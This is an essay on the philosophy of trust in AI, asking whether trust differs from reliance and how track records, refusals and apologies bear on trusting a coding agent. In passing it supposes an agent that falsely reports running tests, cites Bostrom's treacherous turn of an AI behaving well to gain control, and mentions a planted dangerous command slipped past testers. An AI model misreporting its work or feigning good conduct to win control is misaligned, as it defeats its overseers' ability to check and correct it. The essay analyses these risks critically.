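In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier distinguishes trusting someone, which means relying on their good will, from relying only on their habits. The philosopher Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier remarks, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Shoppers who have heard about poisoned food may still buy from the same shop because they expect its new security guards to frighten poisoners away.

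Many philosophers have used this distinction to argue that nobody can trust a machine.

1. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed.
2. Only a trustee with motives or commitments can betray people or let them down.
3. Machines have neither.

Mark Ryan applied an argument of this kind to AI in 2020, holding that AI systems have no emotions and can't bear responsibility for what they do. He accepted that they satisfy the definition of trust as a rational expectation, but argued that this definition describes only reliance. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) discusses other critics who call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense".

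Philosophers who accept the second premise disagree about what a trustee needs. Baier says a trustee needs good will. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient can trust a doctor who finds him irritating. Karen Jones at first required good will but said the trustee must also be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Jones later dropped good will from her definition and required the trustee to be competent and to treat the other person's dependence as a compelling reason to act.

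Katherine Hawley dropped motives from her account of trust. She holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions*, quotes her example of a glass vase. I can demand an apology if you promise to look after my vase and carelessly break it, but not if a shelf collapses under it. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample to Hawley's account. A sailor whose ship had sunk trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were safe on lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. He felt betrayed when the rescuers did their duty.

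These differences matter more for AI agents than for shelves. Baier's account excludes any machine that can't wish its user well. Jones's requires a trustee that can recognise when someone is counting on it. A language model can read "I need this by Friday" and change what it does, but it is hard to say whether it treats the user's need as a reason to do so. Hawley's account is the easiest to satisfy, because a trustee only has to act in line with its commitments, whatever its motives, and a commitment can come with a role. A coding agent may say that it will leave the payment code alone and then do so, though it is unclear whether a program can make a commitment or only produce the words. The third premise, which is obviously true of a shelf, therefore needs an argument when it is applied to such an agent.

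The first premise is also weaker than it looks. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the literature overlooks Baier's phrase "or at least let down" and treats every breach of trust as a betrayal. People may not even feel let down when some kinds of trust are broken. Parents who lend their teenager the car, half expecting him to misuse it, may be only disappointed when he does.

The premise also implies that software agents never trust each other, because a program that runs TRAVOS can't feel betrayed. Mariarosaria Taddeo's 2010 account of trust between artificial agents implies the opposite. An agent in her account works out how often a possible partner has succeeded at similar tasks and trusts it if the proportion is above a threshold. The trusting agent benefits because it can delegate without supervising. Trust here is more than an estimate, since two agents could make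 the same estimate and only one of them stop supervising. A follower of Baier can still call this unsupervised reliance, but would then agree with Taddeo about everything the agents do and disagree only about what to call it.

Everett and colleagues cite a study of ordinary usage in which people accepted "I trust the AI" as a normal sentence, but not the same sentence about the moon or a number. They also cite evidence that people apply social rules to machines and see personalities in them. This is good evidence about how people think of AI, but it doesn't refute the philosophers, who can reply that people are mistaken. A ladder would also have been a better comparison than the moon, because people depend on ladders and ladders can fail. If people find "I trust this ladder" just as natural, then "trust" also covers plain reliance, and its use for AI shows very little about social agents.

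### Keeping count

Suppose a woman writes down every evening whether her husband came home when he said he would. Even if the record is perfect, we would hesitate to say she trusts him.

One argument against calling this trust is that trusting people means leaving them partly unwatched, and keeping count of their successes and failures is a way of watching them. On this view, someone who is also ready to withdraw after a few failures has not fully committed, so she is managing a risk rather than trusting. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry raises a similar worry about Hardin, whose rational truster can never trust anyone completely because she stays open to contrary evidence. Hieronymi says that if you believe a friend only because her statements have usually proved true, you are treating her "like a good thermometer".

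Simpson describes Lawrence Becker's dilemma about trust. If trust is just sound strategy, we could drop the word and speak of strategy, but if it is anything else, it looks like gullibility. Oliver Williamson thought the word was redundant in business and reserved it for family, friends and lovers. Becker instead concluded that trust must be a disposition that doesn't depend on how trustworthy we believe the other person is.

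But nearly all trust can be withdrawn. Faulkner's friend would presumably change her mind if she saw a clear recording of the murder. She needs more evidence than a stranger would. Someone with a long record to go on also needs more evidence, so one failure hardly changes their trust.

Counting failures is also different from checking the agent's work. The programmer could count only the failures that come to light by themselves and read none of the agent's changes. If a good record leads her to check less, then counting has increased her trust in the agent by the objection's own standard.

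The husband's case is persuasive mainly because he would be hurt if he found the notebook. In Simpson's milder example, you insult someone if you ask her the way to the station and then ask the person next to her, because you show that you doubt her honesty or competence. Opening a second navigation app doesn't insult the first, so the objection loses much of its force when the trustee is a machine that can't be wronged. People who think machines lack everything that betrayal requires have especially little reason to object that counting is disrespectful to them.

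Counting does exclude one thing people value in trust, not having to think about it. Baier compares trust to air, which we notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted. The programmer who keeps a tally may be better off without that ease, since the testers who approved a planted dangerous command after fifty harmless requests may have had something very like it.

### A thermostat and a coding agent

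Suppose a thermostat has kept a house at the right temperature on each of 1,000 nights, and a coding agent has succeeded at 40 tasks and failed at 10. The agent has also refused eight tasks and explained why each time. For example, it turned down one migration because the latest backup was three weeks old.

| What trust requires | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| A high enough probability of success (Gambetta) | Yes, at 0.999 | At 0.79, only if a failure does limited harm |
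| An interest in keeping the relationship (Hardin) | No | Only if it has such an interest |
| Good will (Baier) | No | Only if it can wish its user well |
| Treating the user's dependence as a reason (Jones) | No | Only if it can recognise that dependence |
| A commitment (Hawley) | No | Only if it can make one |
| Suspended doubt (Möllering) | Hardly any doubt to suspend | Yes, if its user sets her doubts aside |

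Baier, Jones and Hawley ask what kind of thing the trustee is, so for them a perfect record doesn't qualify the thermostat for trust, and ten failures don't disqualify the agent. A trust level measures how often the trustee succeeds, which a truster can also want to know.

The value of a track record as evidence also depends on what kind of thing produced it. Unlike a thermostat, an agent that can plan might behave well in order to gain more control, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, even if it is incapable of betrayal in Baier's sense. So the philosophers who insist on motives are right that motives matter, even for someone who cares only about prediction.

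The refusals are evidence too, although they are neither successes nor failures. Suppose the programmer looks into all eight and finds that six of the tasks would have gone wrong. If the agent had attempted everything, its record would have been 42 successes and 16 failures, for a trust level of 0.72 instead of 0.79. The agent can evidently recognize some of the tasks it would fail. Its explanations also help her because she can check them, for instance by looking up the date of the backup, whereas a thermostat gives no explanations.

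An explanation for a refusal can be false, or true but not the real reason. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether the system is ethical and sincere. They argue that people can have moral trust in an AI system even if it isn't really a moral agent. The programmer could estimate part of this separately by recording how often the agent's statements about its own work prove true. An agent that does good work but misreports it would then have a high trust level for its work and a low one for its statements.

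Donati also contrasts a thermostat, which makes a house uncomfortable when it breaks, with more complex systems such as a self-driving car, which can kill someone. She argues that both the philosophers who dismiss trust in AI and those who try to extend the usual theories of trust to it leave out the moral side of people's dealings with such systems. She is right that the stakes matter, but they can't distinguish trust from reliance, because a simple temperature controller in a chemical plant can also kill people, and nobody would accuse it of betrayal.

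### Blame and apology

Suppose the agent reports that it ran the tests, and the programmer discovers that it didn't. If a colleague had done this, she could blame him and ask for an apology, which would mean something if he understood what he had done and intended to act differently. The agent will also apologise if she complains. But if it remembers nothing in the next session and goes on misreporting at the same rate, the apology is no reason to trust it more. If the developer finds the fault and fixes it, she has good reason to discount the old failures, with or without an apology.

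She can still blame the developer, who may have promised that the agent reports its work accurately, and her employer, who may have told her to use it without giving her time to check. Ryan warned that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. That is a good reason to use the word carefully in contracts and regulations, whichever definition is correct. A company whose agent deletes a customer's data is still responsible to the customer, even if its employees feel betrayed by the agent.

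The choice of definition doesn't change the calculations. Suppose two programmers each have an agent with 57 successes and 3 failures. One follows Hardin and says she trusts it, while the other follows Baier and says she only relies on it. If they have the same amount to gain and lose, they should hand over the same tasks, check the same number of changes and stop after the same run of failures.

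Programmers could reasonably disagree about whether to feel betrayed when a coding agent misreports its work, but they should not give it the benefit of the doubt. A friend who asks for the benefit of the doubt is asking someone to stand by her, which is valuable in itself. That reason doesn't apply to an agent, so if the evidence shows that it skipped the tests, a programmer should run them herself.
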